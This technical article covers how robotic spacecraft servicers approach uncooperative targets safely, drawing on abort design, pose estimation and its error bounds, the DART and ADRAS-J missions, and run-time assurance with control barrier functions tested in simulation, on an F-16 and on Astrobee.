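A servicer has to end up touching its target, so at some point in the approach a loss of thrust must lead to contact, and closing speed largely determines where that point is. If a servicer approaches from behind along the line of flight at 5 cm/s, and the two craft touch when their centres are 4 m apart, a loss of thrust within about 14 m leads to a collision. At 2 cm/s the distance shrinks to about 9 m, because a slower craft has more time to climb away and fall back.

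Both distances lie outside ClearSpace-1's 6 m keep-out zone. A zone based on the size of the craft therefore doesn't mark where drifting becomes dangerous, so planners need to calculate that point for each speed. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee passive safety during the close approach, so they rely on the servicer to detect faults and move away under power.

### Designing the escape

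ClearSpace-1 has two kinds of escape. A "cancel" returns the servicer to a hold point, usually the first one, when it has breached the approach conditions but is not yet in danger. An "abort" pushes it harder, onto a path away from the target, when a collision is possible. Leaving the approach corridor triggers a cancel, and leaving the wider abort corridor around it triggers an abort. The designers judged a cancel too gentle very close to the target, so any breach there triggers an abort. Neither escape is available beyond the point of no return.

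Cancelling an approach takes one burn to start the servicer moving away and another to stop it. The designers planned the maneuver so that if the second burn fails, the servicer keeps drifting away. It is a good rule for any retreat to stay safe if later burns fail, because the fault that caused the retreat may also prevent them.

The simulations varied the craft's mass, its sensor and thruster errors, the lighting and the disturbances. No path entered either zone by accident, and the servicer kept control in every close approach. For the abort, the team used a fast simulator to find the worst starting conditions, then repeated those in a more detailed one. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulation, and they demonstrate an abort only after the failure of a single thruster.

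The direction of the burn also matters. If a servicer 20 m behind the target fires its thrusters to move backward at 10 cm/s, it passes about 145 m beneath the target 21 minutes later and is 1.7 km ahead after one orbit. This escape is safe, but moving backward requires blowing exhaust forward onto the target, which can change the tumble that the servicer must match when it returns.

### What safety costs

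Propellant use depends mainly on how much the servicer changes its velocity. For a 150 kg craft with an assumed exhaust speed of 2.2 km/s, each metre per second of change takes about 70 g of propellant. These figures come from the equations above, for the same 5,600-second orbit, and leave out small corrections.

| Step | Time | Velocity change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold directly behind the target for one orbit | 93 minutes | Almost none |
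| Hold 10 m below the target for one orbit | 93 minutes | 21 cm/s |
| Circle the line of flight at 50 m for one orbit | 93 minutes | 11 cm/s to enter and 11 cm/s to leave |
| Straight approach from 50 m at 2 cm/s | 42 minutes | 15 cm/s |
| Straight approach from 50 m at 5 cm/s | 17 minutes | 21 cm/s |
| Abort at 10 cm/s, drift for a day and return over another day | 2 days | About 40 cm/s |

Going around a keep-out zone and waiting for permission to enter it both take time but little propellant, and a slower approach uses less propellant than a faster one. Salvage planners therefore have little reason to hurry.

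But a two-day abort would kill the crew in the earlier rescue example, who had 30 hours of air. The rescue servicer needs a retreat like ClearSpace-1's cancel, which can return the spacecraft to a nearby hold point in less than an hour. The rescue planners also have to accept fewer or shorter holds, and should decide before launch which checks to skip first.

### ADRAS-J's approaches in 2024

Much of the earlier flight experience with uncooperative targets came from military missions that published few details. ADRAS-J is much better documented. The Japanese company Astroscale built and flew the satellite under a JAXA programme to inspect the upper stage of an H-IIA rocket without touching it. ADRAS-J had a mass of about 150 kg, according to a UN presentation by Iwamoto. The rocket stage, which had been in orbit since 2009, is about 11 m long and weighs about 3 tonnes.

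In *Advancing Active Debris Removal*, Yamamoto, Okamoto and colleagues describe JAXA's safety rules for the mission. Far from the stage, the craft had to follow a path that would stay out of the keep-out zone even without thrust. Closer in, it had to stay within a set approach path, and no single failure was allowed to cause a collision. JAXA also chose a target only about 600 km up, so that drag would clear any fragments from an accident fairly quickly.

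ADRAS-J launched on 18 February 2024 and began its approach four days later, using satellite navigation and ground tracking. Astroscale's *Historic Approach to Space Debris* (2024) describes how the craft then switched to its own sensors. By 9 April its camera had found the stage from several hundred kilometres away, and the craft began to navigate by the direction of the stage. Within a few kilometres it switched to an infrared camera and compared the images with a stored model. It was several hundred metres away by 17 April and reached a hold point at about 50 m on 23 May, where it took pictures for a full orbit. It repeated the observation on 17 June.

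On 19 June ADRAS-J began circling the stage at a fixed distance of about 50 m. About a third of the way round, it detected an attitude anomaly and aborted without waiting for a command. Astroscale (2024) explains that its software checks for faults in the craft and errors in its distance from the target. If it finds either when the target is closer than a set threshold, it selects one of several escape manoeuvres based on the craft's position and direction. The company said on 9 July that it had identified the cause of the anomaly but did not disclose it.

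The craft was back at 50 m on 14 July, 25 days after the abort. It completed full circuits on 15 and 16 July, reached 20 m on 17 July in a first attempt at a final approach, and made another circuit on 13 August. Astroscale's December announcement dates the first abort to July, but it must have happened in June, because Astroscale (2024) had already given a June date on 30 July and the company's list of milestones shows no new approach before 14 July.

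ADRAS-J made its closest approach on 30 November. It moved in a straight line from 50 m behind the stage, then manoeuvred to about 15 m below the fitting that a later mission is due to grip. It matched the stage's motion and held there until another anomaly in relative attitude triggered a second abort. If "below" means nearer the Earth, the position offered some protection, since a craft that failed while at rest relative to the stage would have drifted to roughly 105 m below it within half an orbit.

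Astroscale (2024) presents this abort as proof that its safety measures are robust. The two aborts are better evidence than a simulation, because each time the craft detected a real problem near real debris and got away undamaged. But they tested only faults the software could detect, and both began with a problem in relative attitude, which a servicer must control precisely to grip anything. In December the company was still investigating the second abort. ADRAS-J also left before reaching the point where a capture would begin, so it never flew the last few metres. JAXA and Astroscale plan to attempt those with ADRAS-J2, which is due to launch in the Japanese fiscal year 2027 and capture the same rocket stage.

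## Checking what the robot knows about its target

Both of ADRAS-J's aborts in 2024 began with a problem in relative attitude. A target's pose consists of its position and its attitude, or orientation, each described by three numbers. For a tumbling target, the servicer also needs the axis and speed of the spin. If these numbers are wrong, a path that the servicer's computer calculates to be safe may lead into the target. Operators therefore need evidence that these estimates are accurate before they let the servicer into the keep-out zone.

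### Measuring pose and spin

A servicer with one camera usually finds the pose from keypoints, such as corners and antenna tips, whose places on the target engineers already know. A keypoint at Y on the target's 3D model should appear in the image at

y = π(RY + t)

Here R is the target's orientation, t is its position relative to the camera, and π is the projection through the lens. The software locates the keypoints in the image and solves for the R and t that fit them best.

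A single camera can judge distance only from apparent size, so the stored model of the target has to be right. Suppose the drawings show a panel 1 m long, but 10 cm has broken off. Software that relies on this panel will estimate that a target 9 m away is 10 m away, and the servicer will arrive a metre early.

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without a model of the target, from how far a feature shifts between their images. The error grows with the square of the distance. With cameras 50 cm apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a half-pixel matching error (all assumed), the distance error is about 5 cm at 10 m and 1.25 m at 50 m.

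Lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it measures distance directly and supplies its own light, but it is heavy. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) gives 12.4 to 15.3 kg and about 71 W for the type of unit that Mission Extension Vehicle-1 used for docking. A unit that heavy would have roughly a tenth of the mass of a craft like ADRAS-J.

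Markers make the job easier because engineers know their exact size and position. ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which a camera locked onto black-and-white markers that look like QR codes. Such a camera should be able to guide a servicer from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres. However, an uncooperative target has no markers.

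A filter then combines the measurements over time. It predicts the present state from the last estimate and the equations of motion, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the prediction is 50 m, the measurement is 49 m and the gain is 0.2, the new estimate is 49.8 m. A low gain smooths out noise but makes a wrong estimate take longer to correct. The Kalman filter, the usual choice, calculates the gain from the uncertainty in the prediction and the measurement. It can also estimate spin by tracking the target's orientation from image to image.

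*DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) tested a Kalman filter on two sequences of 2,371 laboratory images each, one with the servicer holding its position and one with it approaching. From single images, the mean rotation error was 7.2 degrees in the hold and 2.4 degrees in the approach. The filter brought both below 1 degree. It helped less with position in the hold, where the mean error fell only from 17.8 to about 13 cm. Perhaps part of that error was the same in every image, so averaging could not remove it.

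### What light and damage do

| Sensor | Harsh light and shadow | Reflective insulation | Damaged or unknown shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One camera | Bright parts saturate and shaded parts vanish | Glints move with the viewing angle and can look like edges | Keypoints no longer fit the model, so distance and orientation are wrong |
| Stereo cameras | Both images lose the same features | A glint appears in a different place in each image and gives a false distance | Distances to visible surfaces stay good, but orientation still needs a model |
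| Lidar | Works in darkness, but direct sunlight can swamp the detector | The beam may bounce away or come back by a longer route | Distances stay good, but matching them to an old model can give the wrong orientation |
| Markers | Flare can hide them, and darkness calls for a lamp | Glare from nearby foil can hide them | A bent mounting panel shifts the whole estimate |

A filter can keep estimating through a short gap in the measurements, but if every measurement contains the same error, its estimate will converge to the wrong value.

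Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, point out that neither calibration nor a plausible reconstruction can restore a unique measurement where glare has wiped out the detail in an image. The servicer may need a new exposure, a different viewpoint or another kind of sensor, such as an event camera, whose pixels register changes in brightness instead of recording whole frames. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) shows that an off-the-shelf event camera can still capture a spacecraft's structure under severe overexposure.

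Some camera errors are not visible in the image. Wang and colleagues note that temperature can change a camera's focal length, as it did on the Mercury probe MESSENGER. If a servicer has only one camera, an unnoticed 1 per cent change in focal length causes an error of about 1 per cent in its estimate of the distance to the target.

When nobody has a good model of the target, the servicer may be able to build one from inspection images. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) trains pose estimators without a design model, using neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a scene from photographs. Hadfield and colleagues tried something similar with hand-held tools on the ground. After they deleted a fifth of each tool's 3D model, reconstructing the tools from video raised their accuracy measure by 16.3 percentage points. But their reconstruction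 relied on video with known poses, and a servicer inspecting an unfamiliar object would first have to work those out.

### Synthetic images and real ones

Most of the recent estimators find keypoints with a neural network, which needs tens of thousands of training images with known poses. Almost no such images from orbit exist, so developers render them by computer.

The usual test of whether this works is SPEED+, a dataset from Stanford University and ESA. It has 59,960 synthetic images of a satellite named Tango and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up. The 6,740 photographs in the "lightbox" set were taken in soft light like sunlight reflected from the Earth. The other 2,791, the "sunlamp" set, were taken under a direct lamp that causes hard shadows and glints.

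*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) traces the gap to how the renderer handles light. The synthetic and real images cover the same range of distances, but the renderer shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula that does not reproduce the glints, hard shadows and saturated pixels. Dolgov trained a deliberately simple estimator to see which improvements would carry over to real images. More images and richer features cut its rotation error from 95 to 59 degrees on synthetic images, but only from 117 to 114 degrees on the sunlamp images. The gains from retraining part of the network carried over much better. A good score on synthetic images is therefore weak evidence of good performance in sunlight.

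In ESA's 2019 competition, which used an earlier dataset, the winner's error score was 40 times worse on real images than on synthetic ones, and the runner-up did best on the real ones. The 2021 competition used SPEED+, and its top teams trained on some of the real photographs. EagerNet (2023) then beat them without training on those photographs and with only an approximate model of the satellite. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) predicts the pose directly, without keypoints, to gain speed, but is much less accurate.

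| Estimator | Mean rotation error, lightbox | Mean rotation error, sunlamp | Real photographs in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TangoUnchained, 2021 lightbox winner | 3.19° | 4.30° | Yes |
| lava1302, 2021 sunlamp winner | 6.66° | 2.73° | Yes |
| EagerNet, 2023 | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| *FastPose-ViT*, 2025 | 12.26° | 18.28° | No |
| Church and Nikolian, 2026, one network pass | 1.37° | 1.82° | No |
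| Church and Nikolian, 2026, twelve passes | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

Church and Nikolian believe their errors are the lowest published for these photographs. They adapted an 840-million-parameter version of DINOv3, a general vision network from Meta. For the best result, they combined three trained copies and ran each on four rotated versions of the image. At distances of 2.5 to 9.6 m, the median position error was 2.5 cm on lightbox and 3.4 cm on sunlamp.

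The numbers are impressive, but the test was easier than a real approach. The researchers supplied Tango's exact keypoints and cropped each photograph around the satellite, so the network did not have to find the satellite itself. They also chose some settings using the test photographs, although choosing them on half the photographs and scoring the other half gave similar errors. According to *Event-RGB Fusion*, the SPEED+ team had removed photographs with severe glare.

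Hadfield and colleagues' estimator finds the satellite in each image without a ready-made crop. They trained it on synthetic images, then adapted it to the test photographs over several rounds without using the pose labels. Its combined score, which adds the rotation error in radians to the position error as a fraction of distance, fell from about 0.20 on both the lightbox and sunlamp sets to 0.047 on lightbox and 0.058 on sunlamp. Church and Nikolian, who used ready-made crops, scored 0.027 and 0.038.

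A servicer could gather pictures for this kind of adaptation at a hold point, but it would then approach with a network that engineers had not tested. Wang and colleagues recommend regression tests before releasing an updated component, which would lengthen the wait at the hold point.

### Why confidence is not an error bound

A keypoint network also produces a confidence value, often the height of the peak in a map of where the keypoint might be. High confidence means one spot stood out, but it may be the wrong corner. On a nearly symmetrical satellite like Tango, a network can mirror the keypoints and get the orientation wrong by more than 30 degrees.

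Church and Nikolian's best system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often ones that were nearly black or full of glare. For an earlier version, the median confidence was about 0.9 on good frames and between 0.3 and 0.4 on flipped ones. Discarding the 2 per cent of frames with the lowest confidence removed every flip, though with a smaller network 10 per cent had to be discarded. Confidence is therefore useful for rejecting bad frames, but the researchers found these cut-offs after they knew which frames had failed. A confidence of 0.9 also does not correspond to any particular error in degrees.

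Conformal prediction is a way to turn the network's output into a region that should contain the true pose. Engineers first run the network on labelled images that it has not trained on. For each image, they record

s = max pₖ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

where qₖ is the predicted place of keypoint k, yₖ is its true place and pₖ is the confidence. The score is high when the network is confidently wrong about even one keypoint. For 90 per cent coverage with 1,000 images, the engineers sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold τ.

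In flight, the software draws a circle of radius τ/pₖ around each predicted keypoint and keeps every pose that puts all the keypoints inside their circles. With an assumed τ of 2 pixels, a confidence pₖ of 0.2 gives a radius of 10 pixels, and 0.05 gives 40 pixels. If no pose fits all the circles, the servicer should reject the estimate.

A conformal prediction set calibrated for 90 per cent coverage will contain the true pose at least 90 per cent of the time, on average, if the calibration and flight images come from the same distribution. Synthetic and real images come from different distributions. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) reports that sets calibrated for 90 per cent on synthetic images contained the true pose for 80.4 per cent of lightbox images and 66.0 per cent of sunlamp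 images. For 18.1 per cent of the sunlamp images, the method returned a set that looked valid but left out the true pose. Dolgov's estimator is much less accurate, and the 90 per cent rotation regions for his partly retrained versions contained the true rotation in only 9 to 15 per cent of sunlamp cases.

Chenni and colleagues then calibrated on synthetic images that a second network had restyled to look like the photographs. Coverage rose to about 93 per cent on both sets, and the undetected failures fell to about 3 per cent. But in sample images, the typical circle's radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The restyling also needs real pictures of the target in similar light, and the measured coverage is not guaranteed to hold for another satellite or different lighting.

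Even a valid 90 per cent coverage rate is only an average across images. On synthetic images alone, Dolgov's position regions covered 93 per cent of the nearest fifth of targets but 81 per cent of the farthest. In a real approach, neighbouring frames share the same light, so failures are likely to come in runs. At one frame per second, a 3 per cent failure rate over a ten-minute approach means 18 bad frames. A filter can reject 18 scattered bad frames, but 18 in a row could pull its estimate away from the true value.

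### Checks that can stop an approach

Comparing independent sensors is probably the most valuable check. Suppose a camera gives a distance of 20.0 m with a standard error of 0.2 m, and a lidar gives 19.0 m with a standard error of 0.05 m. The expected error in the difference is √(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.21 m, so the 1.0 m difference is almost five times the expected error. If the limit is assumed to be three times, the servicer should stop, even though the comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The check fails if the sensors share a weakness. The same glare can blind two cameras, and a camera and a lidar that both rely on an outdated model may give the same wrong orientation.

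The servicer can also compare each measurement with the predicted motion. The satellite in the earlier example turns once every three minutes, or 2 degrees per second, so an apparent flip of 180 degrees between two frames must be an error. But if the first estimate was already flipped, later flipped measurements will agree with it. A slow drift can also go undetected because the estimate drifts with it. Repeatedly rejecting measurements or restarting the filter is therefore reason enough to stop. Simple limits on distance miss many errors. In Church and Nikolian's tests, such a limit would have caught only one flip in each set of photographs.

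Old data can be as harmful as inaccurate data. On a small computer of a type that has flown in orbit, Church and Nikolian's network took 0.5 seconds to process four views at 32 W and 1.6 seconds at about 11 W. In that time, the tumbling satellite turns 1 or 3.3 degrees, and the tip of a panel 3 m from the spin axis moves 5 or 17 cm. A filter can correct for the delay if it has the time the camera took the picture. The mission should set a maximum age for the data, after which the servicer must back away or hold.

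Finally, the servicer can compare its error interval with the clearance it has. In the simulated corridor described earlier, a servicer could be at most 12 cm off-centre at the final decision point. If its position is uncertain by 15 cm, it shouldn't go on, even if its best estimate puts it exactly in the middle. This check works only if engineers calibrated the interval under similar conditions, including lighting, distance and the state of the target.

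All of these checks must trigger while the servicer still has room to stop. Strict limits will also halt some approaches that were going well, so a rescue team should decide before launch how many false alarms it can tolerate.

### How DART hit its target

DART launched on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could approach another with no help from the ground. Its target, the working satellite MUBLCOM, was cooperative and carried a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver and reflectors for DART's guidance sensor. DART could not receive commands, so controllers could only watch as the approach went wrong. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how it failed.

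At long range, DART compared GPS readings from the two craft. Closer in, it was supposed to switch to a sensor that bounced laser light off the reflectors. Between 500 and 200 m, this sensor would give only the direction to MUBLCOM. Within 200 m, it would also give the distance and relative attitude.

The first eight hours went to plan, although controllers noticed oddities in the navigation data. Whenever DART's estimated position differed too much from its measured position, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, enough to add 108 m to a position error in three minutes if uncorrected. The estimate therefore drifted again after each restart, and the software reset about once every three minutes.

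The team knew about the receiver fault but had never installed the fix, and most of them thought the software didn't use that velocity reading. Their simulator modeled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect. Late in development, they also lowered the filter's gain, which made the filter give too much weight to its own predictions. Under pressure to launch on time, they did not test the change properly. Investigators later found that the original gain would have stopped the cycle of resets.

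The bad data made DART fire its thrusters repeatedly, using far more propellant than planned. It also threw DART off course. The software would let the guidance sensor begin measuring distance only if DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind MUBLCOM, and DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. From then on, the sensor supplied an increasingly accurate direction but no distance, so DART steered straight at its target without detecting how close it was.

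Collision avoidance started 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. DART was closing at 1.5 m/s when it struck MUBLCOM, while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m/s.

Nearly four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because its software calculated that the propellant was almost gone, although about 30 per cent remained. The heavy propellant use would have ended the mission early in any case, but it did not cause the collision. The same navigation errors caused both. MUBLCOM escaped serious damage and was soon working again.

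A limit on resets could have stopped the approach without anyone identifying the faulty reading. A rule that DART must retreat if its guidance sensor failed to supply a distance by a set time could have done the same. NASA recommended that future craft have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. It also criticised the failure analysis, which covered navigation parts that stopped working but not parts that worked badly.

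### How Orbital Express recovered

Two years later, in May 2007, a servicer lost its navigation data altogether, and both craft survived. The servicer, ASTRO, was practising with a target called NextSat in Orbital Express, a 300-million-dollar mission run by DARPA, a US military research agency. The two were about 10 m apart when ASTRO's sensor computer failed, and the loss of navigation data triggered an automatic abort, Spaceflight Now reported.

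A status report published by SpaceRef (2007) describes what followed. ASTRO's fault protection took it to a hold point 120 m from NextSat, but the separation grew larger than the team expected, and ASTRO lost its relative navigation again. It drifted several kilometres (nearly four miles, according to Spaceflight Now). Controllers switched on the backup sensor computer and worked out a route back. On the return, a guidance sensor of the same kind as DART's picked up NextSat at 150 m, farther than the sensor's specification required.

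ASTRO's fault was easier to detect because the data stopped, whereas DART's faulty data kept arriving. ASTRO also had a backup computer and controllers who could command it. Its abort prevented a collision but left ASTRO too far from NextSat for its sensors to track the target. Planners should therefore choose an escape that ends where the servicer can still find its target.

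## Limiting what the controller may command

A servicer's controller is the software that turns its pose estimate into thruster commands. Even when the estimate is good, a wrong command can make the servicer hit its target. A controller may issue ten commands a second, far too many for anyone on the ground to check. A smaller program on board can check them instead, and change or replace any command that would take the servicer somewhere it can't safely leave.

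### Why some controllers are hard to prove safe

Traditional controllers use short formulas, such as one that turns the craft in proportion to its pointing error, so engineers can work out mathematically how the controllers will behave. But missions that use them need a lot of human labour. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned DARPA servicing mission on which a skilled operator would need hours or days to prepare and verify a single arm operation.

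A learned controller is a neural network that developers train on examples, or by trial and error in a simulator. It can react quickly to situations nobody programmed it to handle, but no line of its code defines the approach corridor. Testing can't establish that the controller will always stay inside the corridor, because trying 100 values for each of the six numbers that give relative position and velocity would take a trillion runs, even with the target's spin held fixed.

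An optimising controller contains explicit limits. A common type, model predictive control, predicts the motion some steps ahead, searches for the best series of commands within the limits, carries out the first command and starts again. The search may run out of time, or there may be no series that satisfies every limit. Sportelli and colleagues let their optimiser break the keep-out limit, at a heavy penalty, when it finds no other solution. This keeps the software running, but the limit is no longer hard. A learned layer in their design adjusts the optimiser's settings but never commands thrust. They tested the design only in a simulation based on the game Kerbal Space Program.

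With run-time assurance, engineers prove the safety of a monitor that checks each command and a backup controller that can bring the craft to a safe state. Both are smaller than the main controller, which engineers leave unproven. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) argues that the method scales well to complex systems because it separates safety from every other control goal. Developers could retrain the main controller without redoing the safety proof, as long as the monitor's assumptions still hold.

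### One control cycle

A servicer that runs its control software ten times a second might go through these steps each time:

1. The navigation filter supplies the estimated position and velocity, with the time of the measurement. If the data are too old, the monitor goes straight to the backup.
2. The main controller proposes a command, such as accelerating towards the target at 0.005 m/s².
3. The monitor predicts where the command would take the servicer, and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
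4. If so, the monitor passes the command to the thrusters unchanged. If not, it sends the nearest command that passes the test, or hands control to the backup.
5. If no command passes, the servicer starts its backup manoeuvre at once.
6. The software logs any change it made.

The log is useful during the flight as well as afterwards. If the monitor corrects nearly every command, that is a sign that the controller or its data are wrong. A mission could set a limit on corrections, after which the servicer returns to a hold point.

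### Working out the stopping distance

The monitor has to look ahead because a spacecraft can't stop at once. For a servicer closing in a straight line, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the closing speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking acceleration and e is the largest error in the measured range. The table assumes a 2-second delay, braking of 0.01 m/s² and a range error of 0.3 m.

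| Closing speed | Travel during the delay | Braking | Range error | Distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 0.3 m | 2.7 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so a small increase in speed late in the approach uses up a lot of clearance.

The formula also assumes that the servicer coasts during the delay. If it keeps accelerating towards the target at 0.01 m/s² instead, it reaches 0.12 m/s before braking begins and needs 1.24 m to stop. A conservative monitor therefore calculates the stopping distance using the worst command that could already be on its way to the thrusters.

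### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions extend this idea to limits of any shape. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the servicer's state x, which includes its position and velocity. The state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0, with the boundary at h(x) = 0. For a spherical keep-out zone of radius r, Meinert and colleagues use h(x) = ‖p‖² − r², where p is the servicer's position from the target's centre.

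The servicer's motion follows

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the commanded acceleration, f(x) is the motion without thrust, which comes from the relative-motion equations, and g(x) describes how thrust changes the state. The control barrier condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, so the servicer may approach quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further. A servicer that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

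The monitor, which engineers call a safety filter when it works this way, then solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) and |uᵢ| ≤ a

Here u_d is the command the main controller requested, uᵢ is the acceleration along axis i, and a is the maximum acceleration the thrusters can supply. If u_d satisfies the limits, the filter sends it unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest command that does. Finding that command is a quadratic program, a type of problem that even a modest computer can solve in milliseconds.

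Distance limits need one more step. Thrust changes the velocity first and the position only later, so u doesn't appear in ḣ at all. Meinert and colleagues therefore replace h with

H = h + |ḣ|ḣ/(2a)

If h is the distance left and the servicer is closing at speed v, then ḣ = −v and H = h − v²/(2a), which is the distance left over after braking. Requiring Ḣ ≥ −γH, where Ḣ is the rate of change of H, gives the least braking the filter will accept:

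u ≥ a(1 − γH/v)

In this line, a positive u means braking. The next table uses the 0.1 m/s case and assumes γ = 0.05 per second. In the table, h is the measured distance minus a 0.5 m allowance for the delay and range error.

| Measured distance | H | What the filter requires | What a simple switch does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 4 m | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 m | 2 m | No speeding up | Nothing |
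| 2 m | 1 m | At least half braking | Nothing |
| 1 m | 0 | Full braking | Full braking |

At 0.9 m the required braking exceeds what the thrusters can deliver, so the optimisation has no solution. The guarantee no longer applies, although the servicer may still stop in time because the allowances cover the worst case.

### Filter or switch

A switch does not interfere with the main controller until the last safe moment, then gives the backup full control. It needs no optimisation, and reviewers can thoroughly test the backup's single manoeuvre. However, it acts abruptly. Sudden full braking blows exhaust at the target and usually ends the attempt. If the main controller takes over again too soon, control may alternate between the two.

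The filter slows the servicer gradually and may let the task continue. A larger γ makes it act later, and with a very large γ it behaves almost like the switch. The filter's weakness is that several limits can conflict, leaving no command that keeps the servicer in the corridor, keeps its camera on the target and stays within the thruster limits.

It makes sense to use a filter for routine corrections and a switch, fed by a different sensor, for cases where the filter cannot find a solution.

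### Results from simulation

Meinert and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller that satisfied the barrier condition, then filtered the network's output. The servicer had to fly around the keep-out zone and enter the narrow corridor described earlier, accelerating at no more than 0.082 m/s² on each axis. The network had four layers of 256 units and was initially trained on 81,027 samples.

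A network trained only to copy the original controller, and flown without a filter, left the corridor and did not settle at the decision points. A simple conventional controller with a filter stayed safe, but it slid along the boundary with constant corrections and jittery commands. The researchers therefore penalised the network during training for commands the filter would have to change, and the filter's corrections became smaller.

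The main gain was speed. On a desktop computer, the original controller averaged 14 milliseconds per command but sometimes took 125, longer than the 100-millisecond control cycle. The network and filter took at most 18 milliseconds on a desktop and 33 on a cheap 240 MHz microcontroller. The researchers simulated the orbital motion throughout, with realistic disturbances, but do not mention including errors in the servicer's navigation. The "guaranteed" in the paper's title therefore applies to the control problem as they modelled it.

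The same group then addressed capture in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). They used separate filters for position, attitude and the robotic arm, and passed each corrected command to the next filter as a known input. This work was also done in simulation.

### Results from the ground and the air

Matthew Abate and colleagues tested a line-of-sight monitor on ASTROS, a ground laboratory robot. Wang and colleagues explain that the monitor calculates an outer bound on the states the craft could reach under limited disturbances, and uses a backup controller to keep the line of sight within its limit. The monitor handles uncertainty more directly than a basic barrier filter, which assumes one predicted motion.

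According to *Simultaneous Control and Trajectory Estimation for Collision Avoidance* (2022), the laboratory robot ASTROS floats on air bearings over a 4 m square floor and uses 12 compressed-air thrusters to move in five of the six degrees of freedom. Overhead cameras locate the laboratory's robots to within a millimetre. Operators of a servicer cannot expect that accuracy near an uncooperative target.

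*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest deliberate test of a barrier method, conducted in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 jet. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the system's limits, which were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g.

Their software didn't solve a quadratic program. It predicted what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and found the smallest safety margin m along the way. It then blended the two commands:

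u = (1 − λ)u_d + λu_b, with λ = e^(−βm)

Here u_d is the pilot's command, u_b is the backup's, and β is a positive constant that sets how early the system acts. λ is close to 0 far from every limit, where the pilot has control, and reaches 1 at the boundary, where the backup has control.

The system completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft within its altitude and map limits. The measured load exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response was more complex than the simple lag in the software's model. A pilot can tolerate that, but a servicer that overshoots a distance limit by a similar proportion might touch its target. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and similar motion near a tumbling satellite would waste propellant.

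### Results from orbit

Astrobee is a NASA robot, a cube about 30 cm wide, that flies inside the International Space Station using fans. Researchers have used it to test two ways of limiting a learned system. The tests took place in real weightlessness, though in cabin air and with people on the ground ready to step in.

In the first test, on 13 February 2025, the network only proposed paths, which a conventional optimiser then corrected to satisfy the speed, thrust and collision limits (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025, *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*). The robot flew 18 trajectories, some around virtual obstacles. With these proposals, the optimiser needed 60 per cent fewer steps when the robot had to rotate, and 50 per cent fewer with obstacles like those in the training data.

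With unfamiliar obstacles, most of the suggestions were unusable, some running straight through the obstacle, and planning took 12.7 seconds on average instead of 11.2. But the optimiser repaired them, so bad suggestions only slowed planning. This is attractive for a servicer, as long as the servicer waits somewhere safe while it plans and doesn't follow any path the optimiser hasn't finished. Astrobee still drifted in parts of the cabin with few visual features, because a correct path doesn't help a robot whose estimate of its own position is wrong.

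Chapin and colleagues gave their network more authority on 27 May 2025, letting it command force and torque directly. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation, with varied goals and robot masses. In about seven minutes the robot made eight manoeuvres, including undocking, two 20-degree turns and two attempts to dock. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the undocking fell short of its 0.5 m goal but stayed within the accepted margin.

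The first docking attempt failed. When the position error passed a set threshold, the software switched to Astrobee's normal controller, which held the robot still. An operator ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked even though the radio link dropped out. The test showed a backup taking over from a learned controller in orbit. It is weaker evidence for run-time assurance in general, because an error threshold doesn't prove that the backup can always recover, and the researchers say that verifiable safety guarantees still need work. They also suspect that the robot had misjudged its position, in which case the backup was relying on the same faulty input.

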